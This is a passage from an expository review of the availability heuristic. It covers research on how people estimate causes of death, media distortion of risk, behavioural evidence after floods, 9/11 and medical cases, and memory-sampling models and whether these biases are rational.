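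In another experiment, 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows some of the average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers).

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate by students told about vehicle accidents | Estimate by students told about electrocution |
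|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Students who had heard the larger number gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, so the absolute figures partly reflect the number they heard. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) later asked about deadliness in four equivalent ways. People put the causes in a similar order each time, but their absolute estimates varied enormously.

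Lichtenstein and colleagues described two biases, the primary one being that people overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. *Perceptions of control over different causes of death* describes a preregistered British study in which people likewise underestimated deaths from cancer and cardiovascular disease and overestimated deaths from injuries, infections, drugs and alcohol. Some of this pattern is regression toward the mean, which any noisy set of estimates will show.

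The secondary bias made the study famous. Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve showing the typical estimate for a cause of death at any given frequency. Estimates for botulism, tornadoes, floods, homicide, accidents and cancer were well above the curve, while those for asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes, stomach cancer, stroke and heart disease were below it. The researchers called the first group sensational and the second "undramatic, quiet killers", and suggested that people overestimate dramatic causes because news coverage and vividness make them easy to recall.

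Both groups of students estimated homicide deaths at less than half the true number, though textbooks often shorten the finding to the claim that people overestimate murder. The first group's estimate of 8,441 is too high only relative to the curve, which predicts about 4,000 for a cause that common. Not every dramatic cause fit the pattern, as estimates for lightning were only about a third of what the curve predicts. Lichtenstein and colleagues did not test statistically whether dramatic and undramatic causes differed.

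They also offered an explanation based on the students' age rather than on memory or the news. Students know few people who have died of strokes or diabetes, which mostly kill the old, but they may well know someone who died in a car crash. Hakes and Viscusi (2004) describe earlier analyses in which people's beliefs depended strongly on how many years of life a cause of death takes and how relevant it is to their own age group.

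Warning people about the bias didn't help. In one experiment, 30 students read that publicity and memorable events could distort their judgments, but they did no better than 22 students who hadn't. In another, students saw the average earlier answer to 19 badly misjudged pairs and tried to improve on it. Among those who also read about the likely sources of error, 53.8 percent gave answers closer to the truth, compared with 52.4 percent of the others. Perhaps people can't correct for ease of recall even when they know about it. But the advice would also have failed if ease of recall had not caused the errors.

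### What the news covers

The claim about news coverage is that it is distorted and that it distorts people's judgments. Plenty of evidence supports the first part. Lichtenstein and colleagues counted the deaths reported in their local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, over 184 days in 1975. The newspaper reported 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide was more common. It reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and none from diabetes or breast cancer.

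Two members of the team, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, published a fuller count in 1979. *Charting Death*, a web project on news coverage, quotes their main findings that there were about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases together, and that the homicide articles were more than twice as long as those about deaths from diseases and accidents. The quotation also gives a figure of almost 1,000 deaths from disease for every homicide. That must be a mistake, because the death rates that Lichtenstein and colleagues used give a ratio of about 92.

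News coverage is still out of proportion to the number of deaths from each cause. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths in 2023 with articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the website of Fox News. It covers the 12 leading causes of death plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of these deaths but received 7 percent of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the United States that year, the ratio was over 18,000.

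The three outlets differed little despite their different politics. But the figures are counts of articles that mention a cause of death, and an article that mentions terrorism may not be about anyone who died in the United States.

Other researchers have found much the same with different methods. In *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020) ranked underlying causes such as tobacco, poor diet and firearms by deaths and by media attention. In one large news database, the two rankings had almost no correlation (−0.02). Tobacco received the least attention, although it caused nearly 16 percent of deaths. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, describe a 2025 newspaper study by Calvin Isch in which homicide and terrorism again overshadowed chronic disease. According to Our World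 in Data, changes in death rates explain only a tiny fraction of changes in coverage.

### Friends, news or dread

The evidence for the second part was mostly correlational. In the 1978 data, causes of death that the Eugene newspaper reported more often tended to lie further above the curve (correlations of 0.59 and 0.56 in the two groups of students). But students could have overestimated these causes for reasons other than the newspaper's coverage.

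To find out what people base their judgments on, Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, turned four explanations into numerical predictions. People might:

- count the cases they can recall among their family, friends and acquaintances;
- go by how familiar the name of a danger is, which the researchers measured by its mentions in German newspapers and, in a second study, by how fast people recognised it;
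- keep a fairly accurate record of how often each danger occurs, with estimates that regress toward the mean;
- know only the average for a broad category, such as diseases or accidents.

To test the first explanation, the researchers asked separate groups how many cases of each danger they could recall. If these groups recalled 30 cases of danger A and 10 of danger B, the researchers predicted that about 75 percent of other people (30/(30 + 10)) would choose A as the more common. They then adjusted these predictions slightly for regression toward the mean.

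In the first study, 110 people in Berlin compared pairs from the 1978 list, pairs of cancers and pairs of infectious diseases. In the second, 80 people compared all pairs from full lists of 24 cancers or 24 infections. Across both studies, predictions from recalled cases were typically off by 19.8 percentage points, and those from accurate records by 20.5. Predictions from familiarity were off by 26.6 points, and those from broad categories by 29.2.

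Despite the tie, the accounts differ on the 199 of 736 pairs in which most people chose the wrong danger. The accurate-records account can never predict that most people will be wrong, because regression doesn't change the order of two frequencies. Recalled cases correctly predicted this in 162 of the 199 pairs, but they also predicted it in 74 pairs where most people were right. Recall also often gave people no basis for choosing. In the second study, people's own recalled cases favoured one disease over the other in only 24 percent of pairs, mostly because they knew nobody who had had either.

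*How Do People Judge Risks* (2012), by Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, tested three accounts of how people judge risks. People might recall cases from their social circle, recall cases from the news, films and novels as well, or rely on the dread that a danger evokes (the affect heuristic). In one study, 33 Swiss students judged 24 cancers, and in another, 85 students judged the 41 causes of death used in a 1978 study. The researchers compared the accounts on the minority of pairs for which all three yielded a prediction.

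When students judged which of two cancers killed more people, recall of cases in their social circle correctly predicted 74 percent of their choices, compared with 54 percent for dread. For judgments about 41 causes of death, recall predicted 82 percent of choices and dread 77 percent. Adding cases from the media made the predictions much worse.

Dread mattered more when the researchers asked how much the government should spend to prevent a single death from each cause. It then predicted the answers about as well as recall did. So people can favour spending more on a danger because they dread it, even if they don't think it kills more people.

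Across the whole list, media recall did not help to predict estimates once the researchers accounted for personal experience and dread. A few individual causes still fit the textbook account, in which media coverage distorts estimates. Homicide was the 15th most common cause of death on the Swiss list, but the 4th most common in what students recalled from the media and the 8th in their estimates. Asthma killed more than twice as many people as homicide, but students gave the two the same median estimate, and none of them could recall an asthma death from the media.

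The researchers measured what people could recall but did not change it, so they can't show that recalling a relative's death raises an estimate. Someone who already believes a disease is common may search harder for cases of it. Most of the students were young women, and few of their friends had died.

### Do dramatic causes stand out in judgment?

In *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024), Pachur returned to the original claim and searched the literature for studies that had used at least half of the 41 causes and had measured both news coverage and estimated deaths. Only the original American study and the German and Swiss studies just described qualified.

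To put deaths, coverage and estimates on the same scale, he gave each cause a relative rank:

relative rank = (r − 1) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of causes and r is a cause's position when the causes are ordered from lowest to highest. The result is the share of other causes that rank lower. In the 1978 data, for example, tornadoes were the 10th rarest of the 41 causes, so their actual rank was 9/40 = 0.225. They ranked above 33 other causes in the Eugene newspaper (33/40 = 0.825) and above 13 in the estimates of the students told about vehicle accidents (13/40 = 0.325). Tornadoes thus ranked 0.60 too high in the newspaper but only 0.10 too high in the students' estimates.

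Pachur classed 22 causes of death as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, based on what the original researchers had written about them. He left out suicide and deaths related to pregnancy, which they hadn't described either way. He also asked 250 people to rate how dramatic each of the 41 causes was. He then tested whether drama predicted the distortion in coverage and in estimates, after allowing for how common each cause really was.

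The table shows his Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 8 means the data are eight times as likely if drama has an effect as if it has none. A factor of 0.2 means the data are five times as likely if drama has no effect as if it has one.

| Data | Coverage, by category | Coverage, by rating | Estimates, by category | Estimates, by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 747 | 28,120 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
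| Germany, 2005 | 1.9 | 62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 15,941 | 19,907 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| All three | 2,430 | 210,914 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The media overrepresented dramatic causes of death in all three countries, although the German evidence is weak when based on the two categories. People's estimates showed a matching distortion only in the original study. With all three datasets combined, drama moved a cause up by 0.256 in coverage, or about 10 places in a list of 41. It moved a cause up by 0.032 in people's estimates, or about one place, and the 95 percent interval (−0.029 to 0.093) included zero.

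The original result may be slightly too favourable to the claim. Some of the statements Pachur used to sort the causes describe the results themselves, such as the remark that the most underestimated causes seemed to be quiet killers. A cause could therefore count as undramatic partly because students had underestimated it. The separate ratings avoid this problem and gave a similar but slightly weaker result.

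Pachur also found eight datasets with estimates but no measure of coverage, and none gave clear evidence that people overestimate dramatic causes. But when he combined all 11 datasets, the evidence against an effect became inconclusive (Bayes factors of 0.40 and 0.67), and the effect of the drama ratings was small but reliably above zero. The data are therefore consistent with a modest bias towards dramatic causes, but not with a large one comparable to the distortion in the news.

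Ranks can also hide errors. In the 1978 list, only "all disease" killed more people than heart disease, and it killed more than twice as many, so if people doubled the number of deaths from heart disease and got everything else right, its rank would stay the same. Pachur calls his measure conservative for this reason, but points out that it did detect the distortion in the media and in the original estimates. Using logarithms of the actual numbers instead would have excluded causes with no deaths. The ranks also describe group averages, which can differ from what individuals do, although the German and Swiss researchers had reached similar conclusions for individuals.

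Even when people easily recall murders from the news, they apparently give them less weight than murders among their acquaintances. Pachur concludes that people consider where a memory comes from and give less weight to sources they think are unrepresentative. In his combined analysis, cases from people's social circles predicted their estimates (Bayes factor 120), but media coverage did not (0.17). Giving less weight to the media would be sensible, because the ranking of causes of death within social circles was closer to the true ranking than the ranking in the media.

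But nobody observed the students discounting the news. The same results would occur if they never thought of news stories when answering, or if they roughly knew the true frequencies and didn't need to recall cases. The second possibility is serious, since accurate records did as well as recalled cases in the German studies.

News may still affect how much people worry. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey cited by Our World in Data, 33 percent of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10 percent of those who rarely did. Worried people may also seek out such news, so the difference doesn't show that the news caused the worry.

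### Flood insurance

People lose nothing if their estimate on a questionnaire is wrong, so economists have looked at what people do after a striking event. A 2014 study by Justin Gallagher examined flood insurance in communities across the United States. The number of policies rose by about 9 percent in the year after a large flood, then fell steadily, returning to its old level after about nine years. In unflooded communities in the same television market, the number rose about a third as much.

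A flood is evidence about the risk, so some increase in the estimate is reasonable, but the return to the old level is harder to justify. Suppose a town's records show 4 floods in 100 years, a rate of 4 percent a year. After another flood the rate is 5/101, or about 5 percent, and after ten dry years it is 5/111, or 4.5 percent. A resident who knows the records should therefore change their estimate only slightly and slowly. Someone who remembers only the last ten years would go from 0 to 10 percent after a flood and back to 0 a decade later.

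Gallagher concluded that people's behaviour fits a learning model in which they forget past floods or have incomplete information about them. Forgetting is close to what psychologists mean by falling accessibility, but incomplete information is different. If newcomers who never heard of a flood replace residents who remember it, the number of insurance policies can fall even though nobody has forgotten the flood.

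Part of the increase may not come from changed beliefs. Homeowners who receive federal disaster aid often have to buy flood insurance as a condition. In a 2017 study of the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, Carolyn Kousky found that the number of policies rose by about 7 percent in the year after a hurricane and that the rise had disappeared within three years. She also found that the aid requirement accounted for part of the demand after disasters. The requirement can't explain why people who were never flooded bought more insurance after seeing a flood on the local news. That result is Gallagher's best evidence that information or recall matters, although people may also learn something about their own risk from a nearby flood.

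### Driving after 11 September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. Driving the same distance is more dangerous, so in 2004 Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal road crashes in the last three months of 2001 with those in the same months of the previous five years. He estimated that about 350 additional people died on the roads, more than the 246 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. In 2006, he extended the period to a year and estimated the total at about 1,500.

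Later estimates vary widely. In 2009, Garrick Blalock and colleagues, who allowed for weather, long-term trends and other factors, estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in total. The monthly figure adds up to 981 deaths over three months, nearly three times Gigerenzer's first estimate. The difference shows how much these estimates depend on assumptions about how many people would have died anyway.

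Also in 2009, Jenny Su and colleagues questioned whether increased driving explained the additional deaths. They found that road deaths rose mainly in the north-east, close to the attacks, and that more of the drivers in fatal crashes there had been cited for alcohol or drugs. They argued that stress had made people drive worse. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with a state-by-state analysis. They found that deaths had risen most where driving had risen most. The increase in driving depended partly on distance from New York but more on how many highways and cars a state had, which suggested that the opportunity to drive mattered as well as fear.

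People evidently don't always switch to driving after a memorable attack. Alejandro López-Rousseau found in 2005 that Spaniards took fewer trains after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004 but did not drive more, and road deaths did not increase.

After the attacks of September 2001, the government closed American airspace for days, airlines cut their schedules, and security checks made flying slower. In an earlier study, Blalock and colleagues estimated that new baggage screening alone reduced the number of passengers by about 6 percent. The attacks also gave people a reason to think hijacking was more dangerous than they had believed. Gigerenzer attributed the change in travel to dread of events that kill many people at once, not to ease of recall. Such dread could stop someone from flying even if they thought a hijacking very unlikely.

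### Doctors after a recent case

Dan Ly's 2021 study of emergency doctors comes closer to isolating the effect of a recent memory. A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, is a dangerous and easily missed cause of shortness of breath. Ly used records from 104 hospitals for American veterans, covering 7,370 doctors and 416,720 visits by patients who were short of breath. He compared how often doctors tested for an embolism before and after one of their patients was diagnosed with one.

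On average, doctors tested 9.0 percent of such patients. In the ten days after a diagnosis, the rate rose by 1.4 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.42 to 2.34), or about 15 percent of the average. Ly found no reliable increase in the following 50 days.

The short duration makes ordinary learning an unlikely explanation, because a doctor who had learned that embolisms were more common than expected should have kept testing more. These doctors also knew of the case from treating the patient, rather than from the news. A recent case that comes to mind easily and then fades fits the pattern well. But the records don't include the doctors' reasons for testing. A doctor might also test more because the case was frightening, or because a near miss made them more careful for a week.

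In a 2006 Canadian study, Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues examined doctors who prescribed warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes but can cause bleeding. After a patient taking warfarin had a serious bleed, the odds that the doctor would prescribe it to later patients fell by 21 percent. After a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke, prescribing did not reliably change. Both events are presumably memorable, so ease of recall alone doesn't explain why only the bleeds reliably changed prescribing. Doctors may feel more responsible for harm from a drug they prescribed than for harm that a drug might have prevented.

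### Availability cascades

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein proposed in 1999 that ease of recall can influence judgments across a whole society, through a process they called an availability cascade. It begins when some people express alarm about a danger, perhaps after a striking event. Others who know little about the danger take the alarm as evidence, while some who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous or ignorant. As more people talk about the danger, examples come to mind more easily, so it seems more likely, and people talk about it even more. Activists or companies who understand this, whom they called "availability entrepreneurs", can start a cascade on purpose.

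Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a chemical dump. In the late 1970s, residents' fears became national news, the government moved hundreds of families away, and Congress later passed an expensive law on toxic waste. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the scientific evidence of harm was too weak to justify a reaction on this scale. They also discussed the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical growers used on apples. They wanted institutions that would protect regulators from short-lived public demands and give people better information about risks.

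These histories show that alarm and coverage can grow together, but they don't show that recall drove the growth. Kuran and Sunstein picked cases in which public concern had become intense. To test the theory, researchers would also need similar events that caused little concern, and would have to explain the difference without appealing to the outcome. Politicians, lawyers and journalists also had other reasons to keep these stories in the news.

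There is better evidence that people can follow others against their own information, which is one part of the process and often reasonable. In a 1997 experiment by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, people took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each person saw one privately drawn ball and heard the earlier guesses. A cascade formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses gave people a reason to ignore their own ball. The experiment didn't involve memory or any risk to people's reputations.

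The claim that public talk makes a danger seem more common looks weaker, because dramatic causes of death, which get heavy coverage, did not rank too high in the German and Swiss estimates. A cascade might still work through worry, or through what people are willing to say in public. Our World in Data notes that in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said that crime had risen over the past year, although crime rates fell substantially over the period. Constant crime coverage could explain this, but so could a general belief that things are getting worse. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people as coverage of a danger grows, and record what they recall, privately believe and say to others.

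## Models of judgment as sampling from memory, and whether it is rational

Several mathematical models describe how people turn the cases they recall into a number. In all of them, people compute a probability from a small sample of memories, and accessibility determines which memories enter the sample. If the resident thinks of five couples, two of whom have divorced, the simplest rule gives an estimated divorce rate of 40 percent. The models differ on what makes a memory likely to enter the sample and on whether people correct for a biased sample.

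### Adding up similar memories

*MINERVA-DM* (Dougherty, Gettys and Ogden, 1999) bases its theory of probability judgment on MINERVA 2, a general model of memory that Douglas Hintzman published in 1984. As *Mathematical modeling of human memory* explains, Hintzman assumed that every experience leaves its own trace, so a repeated experience leaves many. A question acts as a "probe" that contacts all traces at once, and each trace responds according to its similarity to the probe. Dissimilar traces respond so weakly that a few similar ones can dominate the result, so the process resembles sampling, although strictly speaking it uses every trace.

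A trace is a list of features with values of +1 or −1, or 0 if the person failed to store that feature. The model uses three steps:

similarity of trace i: Sᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ Pⱼ Tᵢⱼ

activation of trace i: Aᵢ = Sᵢ³

echo intensity: I = Σᵢ Aᵢ

Here Pⱼ is feature j of the probe, Tᵢⱼ is the same feature of the trace, and N is the number of features that are nonzero in at least one of the two. Judged frequency rises with the strength of the echo.

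Suppose the resident's probe for "divorce" has ten features. A divorce they remember completely has a similarity of 1 and an activation of 1. A divorce for which they stored only five of the features has a similarity of 0.5 and an activation of 0.125, so one well-remembered divorce counts as much as eight half-remembered ones. A couple who quarrelled but stayed together might match the probe on seven features and differ on three, giving a similarity of (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4 and an activation of 0.064. A hundred such couples add 6.4 to the echo, which can make divorce seem common even if the resident knows of hardly any divorces.

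To judge how likely divorce is among couples who married young, the model selects memory traces that are similar enough to "married young", then averages how strongly those traces respond to "divorce". Dougherty and colleagues used these steps to explain availability effects, neglect of base rates (how common something is to begin with), overconfidence and several other biases. In *Integration of the ecological and error models of overconfidence*, Dougherty also derived a testable prediction that people become less overconfident as they gain experience and store it more accurately.

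*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) objects that MINERVA-DM has many adjustable parts and that random noise alone can produce many of the same biases. In its account, people count the relevant memories, and their only error is to misread each one with probability d. Their average estimate is then (1 − 2d) × P + d, where P is the true share. If d is 0.1, the average estimate is 10.8 percent when the true share is 1 percent, and 82 percent when the true share is 90 percent.

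The noise account also predicts when the errors will cancel. For any events A and B, probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. Noise adds d twice and subtracts it twice, so this combination of people's estimates should average zero, and in two experiments it was close to zero. But noise of this kind, like regression, can't push an estimate past 50 percent, so it can't explain the famous-names result.

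### Similarity and interference

Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2023), in *Memory and Probability*, start from two regularities of recall. A cue brings similar experiences to mind, and experiences that don't answer the question can get in the way. When a person thinks about a hypothesis H, such as "the word was an animal", the chance of recalling experience e is:

r(e, H) = S(e, H) / Σᵤ S(u, H)

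S(e, H) is the average similarity between e and the members of H, and the sum covers every experience u in memory. To compare two hypotheses, a person draws the same number of memories while thinking about each one and counts only those that fit that hypothesis. If the counts are R₁ and R₂, the judged probability of the first hypothesis is R₁/(R₁ + R₂).

Suppose someone has seen 8 animal words and 32 people's names. Assume that the average similarity is 1 between words of the same kind and 0.8 between an animal and a name. Thinking of animals then brings up an animal 8/(8 + 32 × 0.8) = 24 percent of the time, and thinking of names brings up a name 32/(32 + 8 × 0.8) = 83 percent of the time. The estimated share of animals is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.83), or about 22 percent, compared with a true share of 20 percent. The person overestimates the rare category because answering the question involves a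 separate memory search for it.

Bordalo and colleagues tested the model online with students at Bocconi University in Milan. Each student saw 40 words one at a time, estimated the chance that a randomly chosen word was an animal, and then listed the words they remembered. The researchers preregistered the plan, with about 240 students per version.

| Words shown | True share of animals | Average estimate | Animals as a share of recalled words |
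|---|---|---|---|
| 8 animals, 32 names | 20% | 22.5% | 40% |
| 16 animals, 24 names | 40% | 41% | 54% |
| 16 animals, 24 unrelated words | 40% | 52.7% | 66% |
| 16 animals, 24 names, with men's and women's names judged separately | 40% | 39% | 50% |

In the third version, replacing the names with unrelated words such as "sled", "pure" and "half" raised the estimate for animals by almost 12 percentage points, although the number of animals was the same. These words have little in common, so "anything else" is a poor cue for them. Asking separately about men's and women's names slightly lowered the estimate for animals, as the model predicts.

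Students who recalled relatively more animals gave higher estimates for animals. But their estimates were much closer to the truth than the share of animals in what they recalled, so they were not simply reporting that share. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that the words people list may differ from the memories they use when they judge.

The experiment supports the directions that Bordalo and colleagues predicted, but not particular similarity values, because they relied on general intuitions about which things are similar. A similarity of 0.8 between animals and names happens to reproduce the first two estimates almost exactly. The third estimate requires animals to be no more than a third as similar to the unrelated words as to each other. That may be true, but researchers would have to measure similarity beforehand to find out whether the model predicts the size of the effect.

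In a second experiment, students saw 20 orange and 20 blue images, each a word or a number, and estimated the chance that an orange image was a word. The blue images were irrelevant to the question, but students recalled fewer orange words and gave lower estimates when all the blue images were words than when they were all numbers. When 55 percent of the orange images were words, students overestimated that share if every blue image was a number and underestimated it if every blue image was a word. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in an earlier experiment.

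Interference can explain this result, but a simpler explanation is that students may have remembered an exaggerated rule that orange means numbers, since numbers appear only in orange when every blue image is a word. The recall data fit interference better, but a student who remembered such a rule might also have listed fewer orange words.

The model may also explain why people forget expenses that have little in common. Bordalo and colleagues quote a *Wall Street Journal* column about retirees who spent an average of $400 a month more than they expected, on things such as a broken garage door, a dentist's bill and a dying tree. Each expense is rare and unlike the others, so people recall few of them when they think of "unexpected bills". In a 2022 study of farmers in Zambia, Ned Augenblick and colleagues linked similar omissions to hunger before the harvest. Prompting farmers to think about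 specific expenses increased their savings.

### Stories, statistics and repeated cues

The basic model of Bordalo and colleagues leaves out statistics, which people often receive along with examples. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann found that after one day a statistic had lost 73 percent of its effect on people's beliefs, while a story about a single case had lost only 32 percent. People recalled a story better when its content resembled the question they were later asked, and less well when they had heard similar but irrelevant stories. A resident who hears the town's divorce rate and a friend's account of one divorce may therefore rely on both today but mostly on the friend's account tomorrow.

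Enke, Schwerter and Zimmermann (2024) asked people to estimate the value of imaginary companies from good and bad news. When similar pieces of news came with the same story and picture, new good news reminded people of earlier good news, and their estimates rose too far. Unlike the word experiments, this task required people to combine information over time, and they overreacted to the latest news because they recalled a biased sample of the earlier news.

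Some judgments depend more on attention than on recall. In *How People Use Statistics*, a working paper first circulated in 2023, Bordalo and colleagues gave people problems that stated all the necessary numbers. Many answers clustered around one number in the problem, as if people had used that statistic and ignored the others. Sampling a few memories would not naturally produce such clusters.

### Sampling what matters most

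None of these models gives a special place to events with serious consequences. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that people should think of such events more often than their probability warrants. In their model, utility-weighted sampling, an outcome comes to mind with a probability proportional to:

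p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

Here p(o) is the probability of outcome o, u(o) is its utility (how good or bad it is for the person), and ū is the average utility they have come to expect.

For example, a machine might cost $1 to run in 99 weeks out of 100 and $100 in the remaining week. If ū is zero, the expensive week has a weight of 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the cheap weeks have a total weight of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Expensive weeks therefore make up 1/1.99, or about half, of the weeks that come to mind, although only one week in 100 is expensive.

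A plain average of these memories would put the weekly cost at about $51, when it is $1.99. The model corrects for this by dividing the influence of each memory by the same factor that made it easy to recall. Suppose the owner recalls two expensive weeks, each with a weight of 1/100, and two cheap ones, each with a weight of 1. The estimated cost is (0.01 × 100 + 0.01 × 100 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1)/2.02, or $1.98.

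If the owner makes this correction when estimating cost but judges frequency by counting memories, they will get the cost almost right but still say that half of all weeks are expensive. In the same way, a person could overestimate how often disasters happen without overreacting to them.

Lieder and colleagues' own model applies the correction to frequency too. Its frequency estimates are still too high because the samples are small. With four memories, there is a 6 percent chance that all four are of expensive weeks, which leaves the owner no cheap week to weigh them against. The frequency estimate averages 7.6 percent across samples of four, instead of the correct 1 percent. With ten memories, the average falls to 1.4 percent. The cost estimate is too high for the same reason, averaging about $8.50 for samples of four.

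Lieder and colleagues accept such errors because they care about whether the decision is right. They give the example of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, where surviving is worth 1 and dying is worth −1,000,000,000. Someone who imagined outcomes according to their true probabilities would need to imagine 51 to be 99.99 percent sure of considering death. Someone using utility-weighted sampling needs to imagine only one, and makes the right choice despite overestimating the expected harm about sixfold.

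This argument is strongest when one outcome is so bad that it determines the decision. It is weaker for the machine, whose owner might need an accurate cost estimate to decide whether to replace it. With samples of four memories, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated cost is about $25 under utility-weighted sampling, compared with about $5 for a fair sample. Utility-weighted sampling is more accurate only with larger samples. With 20 memories, its error is about $0.60, compared with $2.20 for a fair sample.

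Lieder and colleagues derived their sampling rule by minimising random variation, which is a good approximation to minimising total error when the sample is large. But they use the model to explain judgments from small samples. When they fitted it to experiments, they typically estimated that people drew between one and ten memories per decision.

### Extreme outcomes in memory and choice

Elliot Ludvig, Christopher Madan and Marcia Spetch have provided much of the evidence that extreme outcomes are easier to remember. In a 2014 experiment that Lieder and colleagues describe, people repeatedly chose between doors and learned the odds only by seeing how many points they won or lost. In some choices, one door always gave 20 points and the other gave 40 or nothing with equal probability. In others, one door always took away 20 points and the other took away 40 or nothing.

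Although the two outcomes of each risky door were equally common, most people thought first of the extreme one. They also judged the 40-point loss more frequent than the zero from the same door. By the last block of choices, they chose the risky door 45 percent of the time for gains and 35 percent for losses. People who are told the odds usually do the reverse, taking more risks to avoid losses than to make gains.

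The researchers then added 40 points to every outcome, so that nobody could lose anything. The worst outcome was now zero, and people chose the door that could produce it only 14 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the door that could produce the best outcome. Whether an outcome is extreme therefore seems to depend on the other outcomes in the situation, not on whether it is a large loss. In another experiment, they added doors with outcomes twice as large, and the difference between the original gains and losses shrank.

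Regression can't explain these memory effects, because the extreme outcomes were no rarer than the moderate ones from the same doors. The evidence that memory affects choice is weaker. People who thought first of the big win took more risks for gains, and people who thought first of the big loss took fewer risks for losses. But someone who is especially sensitive to losses might both remember them better and avoid them more, without the memory causing the choice.

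Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people to estimate how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, then excluded 22 participants for failing attention checks. The remaining participants overestimated events more when they rated them as more extreme (rank correlation 0.46). They overestimated suicide by 927 percent and divorce by 27 percent. But more extreme events also tended to be rarer (correlation −0.67), so regression could explain much of this result, as Lieder and colleagues acknowledge. Participants did not reliably overestimate serious injury or illness, although it was among the five most extreme events.

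Utility-weighted sampling correctly predicts that extreme outcomes will come to mind first, but its first version exaggerated the effect. For outcomes that occurred half the time, it predicted average frequency estimates of 83 to 90 percent. A version that learns from experience was more accurate, but it has seven adjustable parameters. Fitting it to one experiment required assuming that people had expected to win 560 points per choice, in a game where the most they could win was 40. When fitted to another set of experiments, it treated 64 percent of choices as random.

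### The argument over rationality

Someone who considers these biases an efficient use of memory needs four premises:

- Memory makes information accessible roughly in proportion to how likely a person is to need it.
- Recalling more cases takes time, so it can be sensible to stop after a few.
- A small sample slanted towards important outcomes leads to better decisions than a fair sample of the same size.
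- People's samples are slanted in this way and by about the right amount.

John Anderson and Lael Schooler's *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991) provides the best-known evidence that memories are easier to retrieve when they are more likely to be needed. Anderson and Schooler studied two years of *New York Times* headlines, the words parents used with children, and the senders of Anderson's email. A word was more likely to appear on a given day if it had appeared recently or often, and the probability fell with time much as people's recall does. On this view, the activation formula in ACT-R estimates how likely a memory is to be useful now, and forgetting keeps outdated information from interfering.

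Critics can accept this and still doubt that it justifies judging frequency by what comes to mind. Someone who follows the news will often need the word "murder" to understand a headline, but that doesn't make murder a common cause of death. To judge frequency well, people would have to take into account where their memories came from, as Pachur suggests they do.

Small samples are easier to defend. Suppose one of two routes to work is faster on 70 percent of days. A driver who recalls one random day and takes the route that was faster then will be right 58 percent of the time. Recalling three days and following the majority raises this to 61 percent, and knowing the exact odds raises it only to 70 percent. Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that very few samples are often enough when time is valuable. But this doesn't justify errors that a little more effort would remove, such as ranking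 two Hebrew letters wrongly, which students avoided by listing countries first.

Whether a slanted sample helps depends on the decision, as the roulette and machine examples show. Lieder and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people hold less accurate beliefs but take better actions. That trade-off may be good for someone deciding whether to wear a helmet, but it is bad for a doctor who has to tell a patient how common a side effect is, because the patient needs the frequency itself.

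Nobody has yet shown that people's samples are skewed by the right amount. Lieder and colleagues concede that they had no independent measure of how long it takes to imagine an outcome. If it takes very little time, people should imagine many more outcomes and show much smaller biases than they do. Their results therefore show only that the biases could be rational. It is circular to estimate the number of samples from people's errors and then call those errors efficient for that number.

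The other memory models have a similar weakness. Bordalo and colleagues object that MINERVA-DM needs extra assumptions to explain the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of them alone. But their own basic model omits fame and extremity, so it doesn't cover the famous-names result. It would also need extending to explain why a list of unlikely diseases can lower the estimate for disease as a whole. Such extensions may be correct, but a known result gives little support to an extension made to explain it.

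The two sides make different predictions. If people choose the size of their samples efficiently, their biases should shrink when accuracy is worth more and grow when they are rushed, whereas higher stakes should help much less if people don't notice that their memories are slanted. Payment didn't remove the errors in the letter and path studies, but the sums were probably too small to settle the question.

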